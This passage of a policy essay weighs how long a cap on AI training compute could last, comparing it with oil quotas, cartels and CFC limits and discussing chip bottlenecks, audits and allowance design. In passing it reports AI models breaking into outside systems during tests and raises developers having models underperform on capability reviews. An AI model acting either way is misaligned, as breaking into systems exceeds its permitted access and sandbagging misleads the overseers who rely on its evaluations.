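The cap could also become irrelevant without anyone attacking it, as Japan's export limit did when shipments fell below it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that shortages of power or capital may slow compute growth anyway. If developers no longer wanted to increase their compute by more than 58% a year, the cap would remain in law without restricting anyone.

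### Whether AI's speed would shorten its life

Between 1937 and 1955, American oil imports grew by about 10% a year relative to domestic production. At that rate, the ratio of imports to domestic production would take 24 years to grow tenfold. In the example of a foreign developer, the ratio of its compute to the limit grows tenfold in two years, because it more than triples each year. A cap that doesn't cover foreign developers might therefore lose most of its effect within two to four years, even if Congress took much longer to repeal it.

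AI systems that improve AI could shorten this further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such progress would accelerate on its own, without any growth in training compute or human labour. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The current figure is about 9%, but they think it has been rising. Below 15%, a limit on compute should slow progress over time. Above it, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating under the cap, and compute would become a much poorer measure of what a model can do. The calculation relies on limited data, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to how soon AI research could reach the threshold.

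### Why it might last longer

A compute cap would have some advantages over Texas's oil limits, which thousands of producers could evade by pumping at night. The United Nations estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Governments could use this bottleneck to enforce a cap, much as Congress enforced oil limits by banning interstate shipments of hot oil. An outsider with money and good algorithms might still be unable to buy enough chips.

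Regular records would also reveal cheating sooner. Larsen and Dean, who propose a 15% cap on capabilities research, suggest that companies publish audited accounts of their compute every two weeks. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Companies could then trust rivals' claims to be holding back, as the Sugar Institute's members did through weekly meetings. Checks built into the chips would require less trust in auditors, but among experts consulted by the United Nations, the most optimistic expect production at scale within two years and the most pessimistic think such checks are impossible.

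AI developers may fear the consequences of their own growth, whereas most cartel members wanted higher profits and had no reason of their own to fear extra output. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing, by IFP's count, and several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests this year. Another serious accident could lead governments to tighten a cap, as evidence of ozone loss led them to tighten the limits on CFCs. But if the cap helped prevent accidents, the fear that led people to support it might fade.

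Fear of harsher rules could last longer. IFP, a think tank, warns that without preparation a crisis could produce crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres. Developers that thought this likely would have a reason to defend a moderate cap, just as fear of harsher rules gave DuPont a reason to accept an international limit on CFCs. They would have this reason only while the threat of the harsher rule remained credible.

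### Design choices and their costs

| Design choice | Reason from history | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A baseline date that has already passed | Firms build up quantities before a future date | Leaders may start far above the limit |
| Auctioned, temporary allowances | Free, permanent taxi licences became valuable property | Developers have less reason to support the cap |
| Scheduled reviews | CFC limits could follow new evidence | Each review invites lobbying |
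| Coverage of outsiders | Imports and app cars weakened older limits | Foreign agreement and inspections take time |
| A limit on experiments as well as final runs | Airlines spent their savings on extra flights | Auditors need access to confidential research |

Auctions would give the government the quota rent, leaving developers with less windfall profit for it to tax. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances because they fear companies would move abroad to avoid paying. A compromise is to give most allowances away and auction the rest. In the example based on their model, a company breaks even with free allowances for 83% of its past use, so a regulator could hold back up to 17% without making the company worse off. The right share for real developers is unknown and would depend on the allowance price and on how many customers better models attracted.

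Allowances that expired each year would not become permanent property, but developers would have a reason to use them up, even on runs they did not need. Letting developers save allowances would avoid this waste but risk sudden jumps in run size. A developer that skipped one year and kept its right to grow could increase its largest run by a factor of 2.5 the following year.

Scheduled reviews could use measurements of capability as well as compute. If algorithms improved faster than expected, the regulator could lower the permitted growth rate. Developers would then want their models to score badly, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. Reviews also need a rule for what happens if politicians cannot agree. Opponents can end a cap that expires by default just by delaying the decision, but a cap that continues by default may outlast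 its purpose.

Extending a cap to developers outside it would probably do the most to make it last, and is the hardest step to arrange. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing American developers alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The United States could cap its own developers first, then offer other countries access to chips if they accepted the same limit, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade to attract members. But China would have less reason to join if it could already make enough advanced chips.
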